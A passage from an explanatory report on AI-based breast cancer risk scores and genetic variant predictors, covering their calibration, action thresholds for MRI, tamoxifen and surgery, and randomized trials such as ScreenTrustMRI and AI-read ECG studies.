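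Chen and colleagues found that the same score can mean different things in different genes, which is a problem for converting scores into evidence with a single set of cutoffs. Their estimates of the prior ranged from nearly 0% to 32% across 648 genes. They calculated separate cutoffs for 132 genes with enough classified variants. With these cutoffs, 93% of already classified variants in MSH2, a gene linked to inherited bowel cancer, received evidence in the right direction, compared with 53% under the general REVEL cutoffs. A score can therefore be well calibrated across all genes but misleading in one of them, much as Clairity's score performed acceptably across all women but not in those under 50.

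ACMG, AMP, CAP and ClinGen are preparing version 4.0 of the rules, which will use points throughout. In a trial run reported in *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*, Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues gave laboratories 30 variants to classify. One missense variant, marked "Predict data only," was expected to get 8 points, and all 25 classifications of it were "likely pathogenic." This result seems to contradict the conclusion that a score alone is not enough.

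The poster doesn't define "predict data." In the 2015 rules, the category for predictive evidence also includes facts about other variants, such as a known harmful change at the same position, so some of the 8 points may not have come from a computer score. If all 8 did, the final rules would allow something that the present rules forbid. ClinGen, the consortium that runs the pilot, describes v4.0 as a draft and says its calculator is not intended for clinical use. In July 2026, ClinGen was still changing how the calculator awards some points, according to its *All v4 Pilot Calculator UI News* (2026).

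### Accuracy in BRCA1 and BRCA2

BRCA1 is an unusually good gene for testing the predictors, because researchers have made thousands of single-letter changes to it in human cells that need it to survive. If a variant disables the protein, the cells carrying it die out. Ramadane-Morchadi, Rotenberg and colleagues (2025), in *ACMG/AMP interpretation of BRCA1 missense variants*, compared AlphaMissense with the results for 1,519 missense variants in two critical parts of the protein. Of these variants, 337 had disabled the protein and 1,182 had not.

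AlphaMissense had an AUC of 0.93, far better than any mammogram score, against 0.90 for BayesDel, the program that the expert panel for BRCA1 uses. At a cutoff of 0.75, AlphaMissense identified 84% of the damaging variants and correctly classified 88% of the others as harmless. Because harmless variants were much more common, a third of the 426 variants it flagged worked normally in the cells. A flag at this cutoff has a likelihood ratio of about 7, which is moderate evidence. It raises the probability that a variant is damaging from a prior of 10% to about 44%.

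These figures somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because Ramadane-Morchadi and colleagues left out 119 variants with intermediate results and chose the cutoff using the same data they tested it on. The developers' cutoff for a harmful variant, 0.56, gave weaker evidence of harm in BRCA1.

AlphaMissense was least useful for amino acids on the protein's surface, where a low score was not significant evidence that a variant was harmless. Ramadane-Morchadi and colleagues suggest that the programs mostly detect changes that make a protein unstable. A change deep inside a protein usually does harm by disturbing its folding, so a variant there is probably harmless if the folding looks fine. On the surface, a variant can leave the folding intact and still stop the protein from attaching to a partner.

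Much of BRCA1 outside its critical regions has no fixed shape for a structure-based model to use. All 38 missense variants that the expert panel had classified as pathogenic by August 2024 were in the two regions studied. For most of the rest of the protein, the panel ignores computer scores and treats a missense change's location as strong evidence that it is harmless.

A partial explanation improved the predictions. Ramadane-Morchadi and colleagues used separate software to calculate how much each variant would destabilize the protein, then looked at data from 53,572 women with breast cancer and 48,048 without. Variants that AlphaMissense flagged were associated with 4.7 times the odds of breast cancer (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.8). Flagged variants that the stability calculation also showed to be damaging were associated with more than six times the odds, while the other flagged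 variants were not associated with higher risk. The women had only 33 different flagged variants in total, so the result is promising but not settled. It suggests that a physical reason for a score can help show which scores to believe.

The evidence for these predictions is weaker in BRCA2 than in BRCA1. *Using AI-predicted protein structures as a reference to predict loss-of-function activity* compared predictors with laboratory results in BRCA1, BRCA2 and two related genes. AlphaMissense ranked among the best in all four, but only in regions with a stable structure. In health records from a large US research program, Chen and colleagues found that BRCA2 variants with the strongest AlphaMissense evidence were associated with about 2.5 times the odds of disease, compared with 6.5 times for BRCA1. REVEL scores showed no significant association with disease in BRCA2.

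Programs also differ on individual variants. *Comprehensive evaluation of AlphaMissense predictions by evidence quantification* examined 2,180 variants of uncertain significance that older programs had classified as harmful. AlphaMissense also classified 75% of them as harmful, but classified 15% as benign.

### Surgery after an uncertain result

Most of the evidence on how people respond to a variant of uncertain significance (VUS) comes from women who already have cancer in one breast and are deciding whether to have both removed. Kurian, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Gaps in Incorporating Germline Genetic Testing Into Treatment Decision-Making for Early-Stage Breast Cancer*, surveyed patients in Georgia and Los Angeles County, 666 of whom reported having had a genetic test. Among those with a VUS, 51% of the women at average risk of carrying a harmful mutation had a double mastectomy,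 as did 43% of those at higher risk. In a survey of the patients' surgeons, half of those who treated few breast cancer patients, and 24% of those who treated many, said they managed patients with a VUS in BRCA1 or BRCA2 the same way as patients with a harmful mutation.

The surgeons' answers are more worrying than the mastectomy figures. Many women with breast cancer choose a double mastectomy for other reasons, so the figures do not show that the uncertain results led to the operations. A better test is to compare women who have a VUS with women who have negative results. Kurian and colleagues did this in two later studies, from 2018 and 2020, and found practically no difference.

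A newer study did find that double mastectomy was more common among patients with a VUS. Nunez, Govind and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Variant of Uncertain Significance (VUS) Genetic Testing Results*, reviewed the records of 326 patients at a Florida cancer center who could have had only the tumor removed. Of the 91 with a VUS, 23 (25%) had a double mastectomy, compared with 35 of the 235 with negative results (15%). After adjustment for age, stage and other factors, the odds of a double mastectomy were 2.2 times as high with a VUS (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 4.4). The abstract compares 39.7% with 24.8%, but those are the shares of double mastectomy and lumpectomy patients, respectively, who had a VUS.

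Only eight of the 23 women had an uncertain variant in a gene known to raise breast cancer risk. For the others, even a harmful variant might not have justified removing a healthy breast. But the study was small, and Nunez and colleagues could not tell what doctors had told patients about their results, or whether every patient had the result before surgery.

In *Rates of Variants of Uncertain Significance Among Patients With Breast Cancer*, none of 103 patients with a VUS and non-metastatic cancer had a preventive double mastectomy. The five who had both breasts removed had cancer in both. Patients who knew about the VUS before surgery had similar operations to those who didn't. The contrast with Florida suggests that how patients respond to a VUS depends heavily on the clinic, and perhaps on how doctors there explain the result.

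For women without a harmful mutation, the chance of a new cancer in the other breast is below 1% a year. Nunez and colleagues note that removing that breast prevents most such cancers, but it has not been shown to help women live longer and it doubles the risk of surgical complications.

### The advice not to act

NCCN guidelines say that doctors should not use a VUS to guide care and should rely on whatever else is known about the patient, such as her family history. For people like the invented patient, who have neither symptoms nor a family history, the ACMG's 2026 statement by Mighton and colleagues goes further and recommends that laboratories generally not report a VUS to them at all. One possible exception is a variant near the top of the uncertain range in a gene where doctors can act on the risk. The ACMG also surveyed 828 people, mostly professionals, and the few patients and patient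 advocates among them tended to want more of the uncertain results reported.

This advice can look inconsistent with the guideline on image-based scores. Suppose the invented patient's BRCA1 variant has a 68% chance of being harmful. Her five-year risk of breast cancer is around 13% if it is harmful, like that of other carriers her age, and about 1% if it isn't, so her average risk is about 9%. The NCCN would advise her doctor not to act on the genetic result, but to consider an MRI for an image-based score of 3.4%.

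The 68% estimate is probably too high for her. The 10% prior comes from experience with clinical testing, where patients usually have some reason to suspect an inherited disease. If the prior for a healthy woman with no family history were 1%, the same strong score would give a probability of only 16%, and her average five-year risk would be about 2.9%.

A laboratory test of the protein or more data from other families may later show whether a variant of uncertain significance is harmful. A woman who has her breasts removed before then may learn a few years later that her variant was harmless. That is a good reason to put off surgery, but a weaker reason to put off MRI screening, which she could stop if the laboratory reclassified the variant as harmless.

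## From a risk figure to an intervention

The invented patient's 3.4% could be high enough to justify one intervention and too low to justify another, even if the figure is exactly right. The risk at which acting makes sense depends on how much good and how much harm the intervention does.

### Deriving an action threshold

Let p be a woman's risk of the disease, and let r be the share of that risk that an intervention removes. B is the value to her of avoiding the disease. H is the average harm of the intervention, which falls on every woman who has it, including those who would have stayed healthy anyway. The intervention is worthwhile when:

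p × r × B > H

Dividing both sides by r × B gives the action threshold, t:

t = H / (r × B)

Suppose a pill halves the risk of a disease, and a woman considers the pill's average harm one-hundredth as bad as the disease. Her risk threshold for taking it is 0.01 / 0.5, or 2%. If the pill cut the risk by only a quarter, her threshold would double to 4%.

A trial can measure r and count the side effects, but it can't measure how bad a blood clot would be to a particular woman compared with breast cancer. Two women with the same score can therefore both read the evidence correctly and still make different choices.

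### Net benefit

The same reasoning can be used to judge a whole model. Vickers and Elkin published the method, decision curve analysis, in 2006. For a group of n people, the formula is:

net benefit = true positives/n − false positives/n × t/(1 − t)

True positives are the people at or above the threshold who go on to develop the disease, and false positives are those at or above it who don't. The last fraction is the weight given to each unnecessary intervention. A woman who would have fallen ill gains r × B − H on average, and a woman who would have stayed healthy loses H. At the threshold, the expected gain equals the expected loss, so t × (r × B − H) = (1 − t) × H, and the loss H is t/(1 − t) times the gain. A clinic that offers MRI at a threshold of 3% therefore accepts about 32 unnecessary courses of MRI for each woman who will develop cancer.

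In a hypothetical group of 10,000 women, 150 will develop breast cancer within five years. A model estimates a risk of 3% or more for 1,000 of them, and 40 of those 1,000 develop cancer. The net benefit is 40/10,000 − 960/10,000 × 3/97, or about 0.001. This is equivalent to offering MRI to 10 women who will develop cancer and to none who won't.

| Who is offered MRI | Women offered it | Future cancers among them | Net benefit per 10,000 women |
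|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everybody | 10,000 | 150 | −155 |
| Women the model puts at 3% or more | 1,000 | 40 | +10 |
| The same, after an error doubles every estimate | 3,500 | 93 | −12 |

The doubling error leaves the AUC unchanged but makes the model worse than no model. Net benefit therefore detects a calibration problem that the AUC misses. It does not measure whether MRI helps anyone, because the formula takes the threshold as given. The model would still score +10 if MRI did these women no good.

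### Three options at 3.4%

Of 1,000 women with the invented patient's score, 34 are expected to become patients. The table shows how many of those 34 each intervention might help. The tamoxifen figure comes from a trial, the MRI figure is an assumption, and the surgery figure is a deliberately generous upper limit.

| Intervention | Share of future patients helped | Women helped per 1,000 | Women treated for each one helped |
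|---|---|---|---|
| MRI | 25% (assumed) | 8.5 | 118 |
| Tamoxifen for five years | 36% | 12 | 82 |
| Removal of both breasts | 100% (upper limit) | 34 | 29 |

Surgery helps the most women but is the hardest to justify, because all 1,000 lose both breasts. Even if it prevented every cancer, it would be worthwhile only if the patient considered that loss less than one twenty-ninth as bad as getting breast cancer. Few women would, especially since treatment for breast cancer may itself involve losing a breast. For the BRCA1 carrier, whose five-year risk is about 13%, the threshold is about one-eighth. Surgery protects for life, so lifetime risk is a fairer basis for the decision. The carrier's is above 60%, but the image-based score doesn't estimate the invented patient's lifetime risk.

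The tamoxifen figure comes from P-1, an American trial that assigned 13,388 women at increased risk to five years of the drug or a placebo. *Tamoxifen for the Prevention of Breast Cancer* (Fisher, Costantino and colleagues, 2005) reports that after seven years, invasive cancer had developed in 42.5 of every 1,000 women on placebo and 24.8 on tamoxifen. Among women under 50, the drug cut the rate by 36% (95% confidence interval 11% to 54%). For women like the invented patient, that interval means between 4 and 18 fewer cancers per 1,000. The true effect may be larger, because after the first results came out, almost a third of the placebo group accepted an offer of tamoxifen or a place in a trial of tamoxifen and raloxifene. Those first results, in *Tamoxifen for prevention of breast cancer* (1998), showed a 44% reduction in women under 50.

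Tamoxifen's main harms were strokes, blood clots and cancer of the womb lining, which was 2.5 times as common on the drug. All three occurred mostly in women aged 50 or older. To weigh these harms against the benefit, *Weighing the risks and benefits of tamoxifen treatment for preventing breast cancer* (1999) compared the number of women expected to have each outcome with and without the drug. It gave life-threatening events, including invasive breast cancer, a weight of 1 and severe events, such as a clot in the leg, a weight of 0.5, but a woman could substitute her own weights.

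Suppose five years of tamoxifen caused 5 extra life-threatening events per 1,000 women of the invented patient's age. (This is an assumption, not a result of the trial.) Her threshold would be 0.005 / 0.36, or 1.4%, and her 3.4% risk would be well above it. But if the drug's real effect were at the bottom of the confidence interval, the threshold would be 4.5%, and she would be better off without the drug.

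A five-year calculation also leaves out later benefits. *Oestradiol and breast cancer prevention* gives long-term results from IBIS-I, a second trial, in which 7,154 women took tamoxifen or a placebo for five years. After a median of 16 years, 7.0% of the tamoxifen group and 9.8% of the placebo group had developed breast cancer. The drug reduced new cancers about as much after the tenth year as before it.

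For MRI, B is the value of an earlier diagnosis, which is smaller than the value of avoiding cancer because the woman still needs treatment. The harms are mostly false alarms, biopsies and overdiagnosis. Many women would accept several false alarms to help one future patient, but overdiagnosis matters more. If treating a harmless cancer does as much harm as an earlier diagnosis does good, 9 overdiagnosed women per 1,000 would cancel the entire benefit assumed in the table.

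So 3.4% is too low for surgery, but it could be enough for MRI or tamoxifen if the assumptions hold and 3.4% is her real risk. Her real risk is uncertain because Clairity's score did not show acceptable calibration in women under 50. If her real risk were 1.7%, tamoxifen would prevent about 6 cancers per 1,000 women, only slightly more than the 5 serious events it was assumed to cause.

### Where 1.7% comes from

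The NCCN's cutoff began as an entry rule for P-1. When the trial opened in 1992, women could join if they were 60 or older, if they had certain abnormal but noncancerous changes in the breast, or if they were 35 to 59 and the Gail model put their five-year risk at 1.66% or more. An average 60-year-old woman has roughly a 1.66% risk, so the rule let in younger women whose risk was at least as high. Of the 98,018 women whose risk the researchers assessed, 59% had a high enough risk to be eligible.

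Before anyone had the results needed to calculate a threshold, the rule determined who could join the trial. It later became the standard cutoff for considering the drug, although many women above it had little to gain. In 2003, researchers estimated that 18.7% of US women were eligible for tamoxifen under the FDA's criteria, but that only 4.9% would benefit on balance.

The NCCN now uses the rounded figure for MRI as well, and DenseBreast-info notes that a woman can reach it through either the Gail model or an image-based score. Targeted Oncology reports that the guideline applies the cutoff from age 35, both to extra scans and to discussions of drugs or lifestyle changes. But MRI and tamoxifen have different benefits and harms, so there is no reason for them to share a threshold.

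The two kinds of estimate may not predict the same outcome. The Gail model predicts only invasive cancer, while some image-based models, such as Mirai, also count noninvasive cancers. In P-1's placebo group, noninvasive cancers made up about 27% of all breast cancers. At that proportion, a 3.4% risk of any breast cancer would mean about a 2.5% risk of invasive cancer.

### One cutoff for every age

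A woman's five-year risk of breast cancer tends to rise with age, and most women over about 58 exceed 1.7% on the Gail model. Her remaining lifetime risk falls, however, because she has fewer years left in which to develop the disease. The NCCN recommends MRI, rather than suggesting that doctors consider it, when lifetime risk is at least 20% to 25%. DenseBreast-info lists the five-year Gail risk that corresponds to a 20% lifetime risk at each age.

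| Age | Five-year risk that matches a 20% lifetime risk | As a multiple of the 1.7% cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 40–44 | 1.34% | 0.8 |
| 45–49 | 2.05% | 1.2 |
| 50–54 | 2.64% | 1.6 |
| 55–59 | 3.3% | 1.9 |
| 60–64 | 4.65% | 2.7 |
| 65–69 | 6.93% | 4.1 |
| 70–74 | 10.85% | 6.4 |

The 1.7% cutoff for five-year risk excludes a 42-year-old at 1.5% whose lifetime risk is above 20%, but includes a 72-year-old at 1.8% whose lifetime risk is far below 20%. If clinics offered MRI to every older woman above 1.7%, women with a stronger case for a scan would wait longer. AJMC's *AI in Breast Cancer Care Outpaces Coverage and Guidelines* (2026) also questions whether there is enough imaging capacity for everyone the algorithms select.

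At 45, the invented patient has a score well above the 2.05% in the table. If it were a Gail result, her lifetime risk would be over 20% and the guideline would recommend MRI. An image-based score may not convert to lifetime risk the same way, because it could partly reflect a small tumor that is already there. Such a tumor would raise her risk over the next few years without making her more likely to develop a new cancer at 70.

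The age problem is worse for tamoxifen, because its harms rise with age. For women aged 60 or older in P-1, the drug cut invasive cancers by 51%. If it caused 20 extra life-threatening events per 1,000 of these women, the threshold would be 3.9%, compared with 1.4% for the invented patient under the earlier assumption. With a single cutoff of 1.7%, doctors would then offer the drug to many older women whom it would harm on balance. IBIS-I instead defined high risk as at least twice the average for a woman's age.

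### Whether the drug results apply to women selected by image

Many women in P-1 had a risk similar to the invented patient's. Women under 50 in the placebo group developed invasive cancer at a rate of 6.3 per 1,000 a year, or about 32 per 1,000 over five years, close to her 34. But doctors had different reasons for considering them high-risk. More than 75% of the participants had a mother, sister or daughter with breast cancer, and she has no affected relatives.

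To apply the trial to her, a doctor must assume that r is about the same for her as for the participants. P-1 gives some support for this. Tamoxifen reduced invasive cancer at every age and at every level of predicted risk, and Fisher and colleagues found that the size of the effect did not differ statistically significantly between these groups. If the relative reduction was similar in women at risk for different reasons, it may be similar in women with a high image-based score.

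But the drug cut invasive cancer by 75% in women with atypical hyperplasia, an overgrowth of abnormal cells, compared with 37% in women without it. Only 47 women with atypical hyperplasia developed cancer, so chance may explain much of the difference. Still, the reason for a woman's risk could affect how well the drug works for her.

The type of cancer matters more. In P-1, tamoxifen reduced cancers with the estrogen receptor by 62% but did not reduce those without it. In the placebo group, 81% of cancers had the receptor, and with that mix the drug would prevent about 50% of all cancers. If only half of the cancers in women with high image-based scores had the receptor, it would prevent about 31%. At a risk of 3.4% and with the assumed harm of 5 events per 1,000, the drug would have to prevent at least 15% of cancers to be worthwhile. The benefit could therefore be much smaller in women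 selected by image and still outweigh the harm.

This makes it reasonable to discuss tamoxifen with her before anyone has run a trial in women selected by image. The benefit of MRI is uncertain for a similar reason. How much an earlier diagnosis helps depends on the kinds of tumors these women get.

### Fewer diagnoses or fewer deaths

Kenny Lin accepts that the scores rank women better than the older tools do. In *Will improving breast cancer risk assessment with AI lead to better outcomes?* (Common Sense Family Doctor, 2026), he cites a review of 16 studies in which the median AUC was 0.72 for AI models and 0.61 for tools that use breast density or clinical risk factors. He objects that nobody knows whether better prediction helps women live longer or better. Without evidence that it does, he writes, the scores may only add to the cost of care.

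The drug trials support his point about deaths. *Current Landscape of Targeted Therapy in Hormone Receptor-Positive and HER2-Negative Breast Cancer* reports a pooled analysis of 28,421 women in which tamoxifen cut invasive breast cancer by 31% but did not reduce deaths from it. One possible reason is that the drug prevents cancers with the estrogen receptor, which tend to be less deadly than those without it. The trials may also have been too small to detect a modest effect on deaths. Preventing a cancer still spares the woman surgery, perhaps chemotherapy, and years of worry. But without a reduction in deaths, B is lower, so the threshold for taking the drug is higher.

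H. Gilbert Welch's main concern is the biopsies and overdiagnosis that result from extra screening. Suppose 1,000 women with a score of 3.4% have yearly MRIs, and after five years 40 of them have a diagnosis instead of the expected 34. Some of the extra six may have cancers that would have caused symptoms later, and others may be overdiagnosed, but nobody can tell which. Comparing survival after diagnosis would not reveal the overdiagnosis, because women with harmless cancers survive and raise the survival rate. Welch says the most useful model would predict "Who's likely to die from breast cancer?", because those are the women doctors could really help (Schwitzer reprints the passage). Debra Monticciolo of the American College of Radiology worries instead that women with low scores may wrongly conclude they can skip screening.

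Supporters of the scores reply that the present system also does harm, because it overlooks most of the women who will get breast cancer. Targeted Oncology cites an analysis of 245,344 mammograms in which 5.9% of the women in the model's high-risk group developed cancer within five years, compared with 1.3% in the average-risk group. Breast density predicted cancer much less well, with rates of 3.2% among women with dense breasts and 2.7% among others. The oncologist Sarah Sammons, in *AI in Breast Cancer Screening Guidelines and Five Year Risk Assessment*, argues that a woman who would once have been sent home for a year may now have an MRI that finds a 6-millimeter cancer. A researcher on BRAIx, an Australian score, told InSight+ (2026) that it could reduce deaths by catching cancers that would otherwise appear between screenings, which often have the worst outcomes.

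The point about cancers between screenings is the best answer to Welch, because these cancers are less likely to be harmless. *AI-Guided MRI Cut Delayed Breast Cancer Detection After Normal Mammograms* (Shroff, 2026) reports some evidence for it from a trial in which the MRIs reduced delayed diagnoses. Sammons's 6-millimeter cancer is a weaker argument, since a tumor that small could be a dangerous cancer found in time or one that would never have caused trouble. None of these replies shows that fewer women die, so Lin's objection stands. It is a stronger objection to offering the test to every woman than to one well-informed woman having an MRI, because she may reasonably value an earlier diagnosis without proof that it saves lives.

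### Predictions that change their own outcomes

Once doctors act on a score, it becomes harder to tell whether the score was right. If 1,000 women with a score of 3.4% all take tamoxifen and it works as well as it did in P-1, about 22 of them will develop cancer instead of 34. The model will seem to have overestimated their risk by about half. If the company then lowers its scores to match, the next woman with the same mammogram will be told her risk is 2.2% and may not be offered tamoxifen, even though that figure came from women who took it.

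MRI can distort the data in the opposite direction. If yearly scans lead to 40 diagnoses instead of 34, the model will seem to have underestimated the risk. Welch has described the same effect in prostate cancer, where doctors look harder for the disease in men with a family history and therefore find more of it. "The risk factor becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy," he told PBS. *Too many cancer screens skew how we understand risk factors, study says*, the PBS article that quotes him, cites a study that found the risk from family history had been overestimated by nearly half. If some women with high scores took tamoxifen and others had MRIs, the two effects could cancel out and make the score look well calibrated.

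Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, work out when such a model does harm. In their main example, a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer builds a model that predicts survival from how fast a tumor grows. It then treats only the patients with the longest predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who would have benefited go without it and die sooner, as the model predicted. The gap in survival between the two groups widens, so the model's AUC stays high or rises while its use harms patients.

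When doctors use a risk model to decide who gets a preventive drug, the model's AUC can fall because the drug works. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a simple case with two groups of patients, where nobody was treated before and doctors now treat the high-risk group. If the treatment works, that group's outcomes move closer to the low-risk group's, and the AUC falls. A hospital that withdrew the model because its AUC fell would end a policy that helped patients.

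They also prove that, in this setting, a model can stay well calibrated after doctors start using it only if treatment decisions don't change or the changes have no effect on the predicted outcome. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions, which is too strong for MRI. A scan could find the same 34 cancers earlier and save some of the women's lives without changing the number of diagnoses within five years. The score would stay calibrated because it predicts diagnoses, not deaths.

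Checking a score's accuracy after its release, as the FDA requires of Clairity, can't show whether patients are better off. To show that, the company would at least need to know which women had extra scans or took a drug because of their scores. Van Amsterdam and colleagues would prefer a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen clinicians and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients.

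## Trials that acted on an unexplained score

A randomized trial can show whether patients are better off when doctors act on a score. Researchers randomly assign patients to care that uses the score or care that doesn't, then compare the outcomes. Randomization tends to make the groups alike in other ways, so in a large enough trial a clear difference in outcomes comes from the score and what doctors did with it.

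An accuracy study tests only whether the score is right. Even if the invented patient's 3.4% is right, she benefits only if her doctor acts on it, the MRI or drug works in women like her, and the good outweighs the harm. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application*, a review of AI that reads heart tracings, warns that high accuracy "does not inherently lead to better clinical outcomes." A trial tests all these steps together, and readers can understand its result without knowing why a score is high.

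Some trials randomize everyone and let doctors use the score in only one group. This tests the whole policy, but the trial has to be very large because most people in it have low scores and get the same care in either group. A smaller trial can score everyone and randomize only the people with high scores. That shows whether the extra care helps high scorers, but not whether it would help everyone else just as much.

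### A second look after a normal mammogram

ScreenTrustMRI, a Swedish trial, randomized only women with high scores. Salim, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe the selection in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. At Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm, the program AISmartDensity analyzed the mammograms of 59,354 women whom radiologists had not called back for further tests. It rated 4,103 of them (6.9%) as "very high."

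AISmartDensity averages the scores of three models and adjusts the result for age. The first model predicts which women without cancer will be diagnosed within five years, as Clairity's score does. The second estimates how easily a tumor could be hidden in the image, based on radiologists' ratings of how hard normal mammograms are to read. The third detects signs of existing cancer, aided by a commercial detection program. The final score ranks women but gives no absolute risk that could be checked for calibration.

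The program is therefore only partly an image-based risk score. The MRI scans found cancer in 36 women. In 20 of them, the score for signs of cancer was at least as high as both the risk score and the masking score. Much of the program's success may have come from detecting tumors that radiologists had missed.

The researchers invited 3,821 of the high scorers. The other 282 were not invited because of a delay in processing their images. About a third of the invited women, 1,315, agreed to take part. They were randomly assigned, 663 to a single MRI, usually within three months of the mammogram, and 652 to ordinary screening alone, which in Sweden means a mammogram every two years. In the MRI group, 90 women did not turn up, 14 had a medical reason not to be scanned, and the other 559 were scanned.

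| Result of the MRI | Women | Per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing suspicious | 464 | 830 |
| Biopsy found cancer | 36 | 64 |
| Biopsy found no cancer | 35 | 63 |
| Suspicious area, no biopsy yet | 24 | 43 |

The 95% confidence interval for the cancer rate runs from 47 to 88 per 1,000 scans. About half of the biopsies found cancer (51%, interval 39% to 62%). Of the 35 that didn't, 24 were of areas that the radiologists had rated "probably benign." Swedish doctors usually biopsy such areas. In a country where doctors prefer to repeat the scan after a few months, more women would wait for that scan instead of having a biopsy.

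Salim and colleagues compare their cancer rate with that of DENSE, a Dutch trial that offered MRI to women with extremely dense breasts. DENSE found 16.5 cancers per 1,000 scans, about a quarter of their rate. The ratio is only a rough guide because the trials took place in different countries with different volunteers. But the program clearly selected different women, since 3,055 of the 4,103 it rated very high were in the second-densest category and would not have qualified for MRI under a rule like DENSE's.

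### Fewer late diagnoses

The main result came out in *The Lancet* on 30 November 2026. The researchers followed the women for 27 months, long enough to include the next routine mammogram, and counted "early detection failures", which they defined as cancers that appeared between screenings, invasive tumors larger than 15 mm, and cancers that had reached the lymph nodes. Hall (2026) reports 4.8 failures per 1,000 women with MRI and 26.1 per 1,000 without in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*.

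Those rates correspond to about 3 women in the MRI group and 17 in the other. With so few cases, the size of the benefit is uncertain. The observed difference was 21 fewer late diagnoses per 1,000 women, with an approximate 95% confidence interval, calculated from these counts, of 8 to 35 fewer. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Hall describes the MRI group as women who had the scan, while *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar* (Gudmundsson, 2026), an account based on a release from the Karolinska Institute, describes them as women who were offered it. This matters because 104 of the 663 never had the scan, and people who skip appointments may differ in health from people who keep them. In DENSE, cancers between screenings fell by about half among women invited to have an MRI and by more than 80% among those who had one, but only the smaller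 figure comes from comparing the randomly assigned groups. Both accounts of ScreenTrustMRI refer to all 1,315 women, which suggests that its main result also comes from comparing the groups as randomly assigned.

The definition of failure seems to favor the MRI group. About a quarter of the tumors that surgeons removed after the scans measured 17 mm or more, and three women had cancer in their lymph nodes. Counting all of these women would push the MRI group's rate above 4.8 per 1,000, so the researchers apparently did not count a cancer as a failure if the MRI had found it. A large tumor would then count as a failure when the next mammogram found it, but not when the MRI did. This has some justification, since the MRI found the tumor up to two years sooner. It also changes the result very little, because nearly the whole difference comes from a drop of 19.4 per 1,000 in cancers that appeared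 between screenings, which were counted regardless of size.

The score itself was also useful. Gudmundsson reports just under 3 late diagnoses per 1,000 among women the program rated low-risk, so even a perfect scan could not have prevented more than that. Among high scorers, MRI prevented about 21 per 1,000. The low scorers were not part of the randomized comparison, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much. A hospital with limited MRI appointments would prevent far more late diagnoses by giving them to high scorers, even without knowing what in their mammograms produced the scores.

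Nobody knows yet whether fewer of these women will die. Deaths were not the main outcome, and following 1,315 women for 27 months is far from enough to show a difference. Finding more early cancers doesn't guarantee fewer deaths. AuntMinnie's *Screening breast MRI may be considered for high-risk women* (2026) reports a study in which MRI found more early cancers than mammography did in high-risk women but did not reduce the rate of advanced ones. In ScreenTrustMRI, the drop in cancers diagnosed between screenings is a better sign than a high detection rate alone, because those cancers are found through symptoms and tend to be aggressive.

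The results are also consistent with some overdiagnosis. MRI found cancer in 54 of every 1,000 women assigned to it but reduced late diagnoses by only 21 per 1,000. The next mammogram might have caught the other 33 cancers while they were still small, or they might have surfaced years later or never. In 2024, Salim and colleagues estimated that the 36 cancers were 63% of those that would otherwise appear by the next screening in a population of about 8,100 women. That estimate assumes that all 36 would have appeared by then, which the later results give reason to doubt.

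### What the trial means for a score of 3.4%

The invented patient could have joined ScreenTrustMRI if she lived in Stockholm and AISmartDensity had rated her mammogram very high. Almost a quarter of the women who had the MRI were in their forties. But a single scan found cancer in 64 of 1,000 trial participants, while only about 34 of 1,000 women with her score are expected to get breast cancer in the next five years, and many of those cancers would not show up on an MRI today. Scanning 1,000 women like her would therefore help fewer of them than in the trial, but would probably cause about as many false alarms.

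If she has a mammogram every year, as many American women do, the benefit shrinks further, because a missed tumor can grow for only one year before her next routine exam, compared with two in Sweden. But she might also have an MRI every year, while the trial gave each woman only one. Salim and colleagues expect later rounds of MRI to find fewer cancers, because the first scan picks up those that mammography has missed over the years.

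The evidence also comes from a single hospital that used one make of mammography machine, and the people who built the program ran the trial. Fredrik Strand, who led the trial, said in AuntMinnie's *AI increases breast MRI's cancer detection 4-fold* that the team was setting up a company to seek approval for AISmartDensity, which is still a research tool. Randomization protects the comparison from researchers' bias better than most study designs do, but a second trial by another team would be more useful than further analysis of this one.

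Extra imaging can work without a risk score. *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening* describes J-START, a Japanese trial in which women aged 40 to 49, not selected by risk, had either a mammogram alone or a mammogram and an ultrasound. Cancers between screenings fell by around half with ultrasound. An image-based score can reduce the number of women who need an extra scan, which lowers the cost and the number of false alarms, but it does not improve the scan itself.

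### Alerts from heart tracings

Researchers have run more trials of this kind in cardiology, where electrocardiograms (ECGs) are cheap and most hospitals already store them. The review of AI-read ECGs found 11 prospective trials.

Yao and colleagues (2021) tested a network that screens ECGs for a low ejection fraction, meaning the heart pumps out too little of its blood with each beat. The trial covered 22,641 patients at 45 Mayo Clinic practices, according to *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*. It randomized groups of clinicians instead of individual patients. According to *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, a positive ECG triggered an e-mail suggesting that the clinician consider an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan that measures how well the heart pumps. The report clinicians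 received described the algorithm briefly and gave a phone number for questions. Clinicians who neither ordered the scan nor gave a reason for declining got a reminder.

Within 90 days, doctors had diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 2.1% of patients in the alert group and 1.6% in the other group, or about 5 more diagnoses per 1,000 patients. Doctors had to rely on the network only until an echocardiogram showed whether the heart was weak. Good treatments exist for the condition, but the trial did not show that patients in the alert group lived longer.

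A later trial of AI-read ECGs in hospital patients, *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, had less effect on these outcomes. Doctors ordered echocardiograms for 17.1% of the patients in the AI group and 17.3% of the others. Within 30 days, 4.3% and 4.5% had died, respectively (hazard ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.17). Both were secondary outcomes, and 30 days is a short time for treatment of a weak heart to save lives. But the two results are consistent, because an AI that does not lead doctors to order more scans is unlikely to change what happens to patients, however accurate it is.

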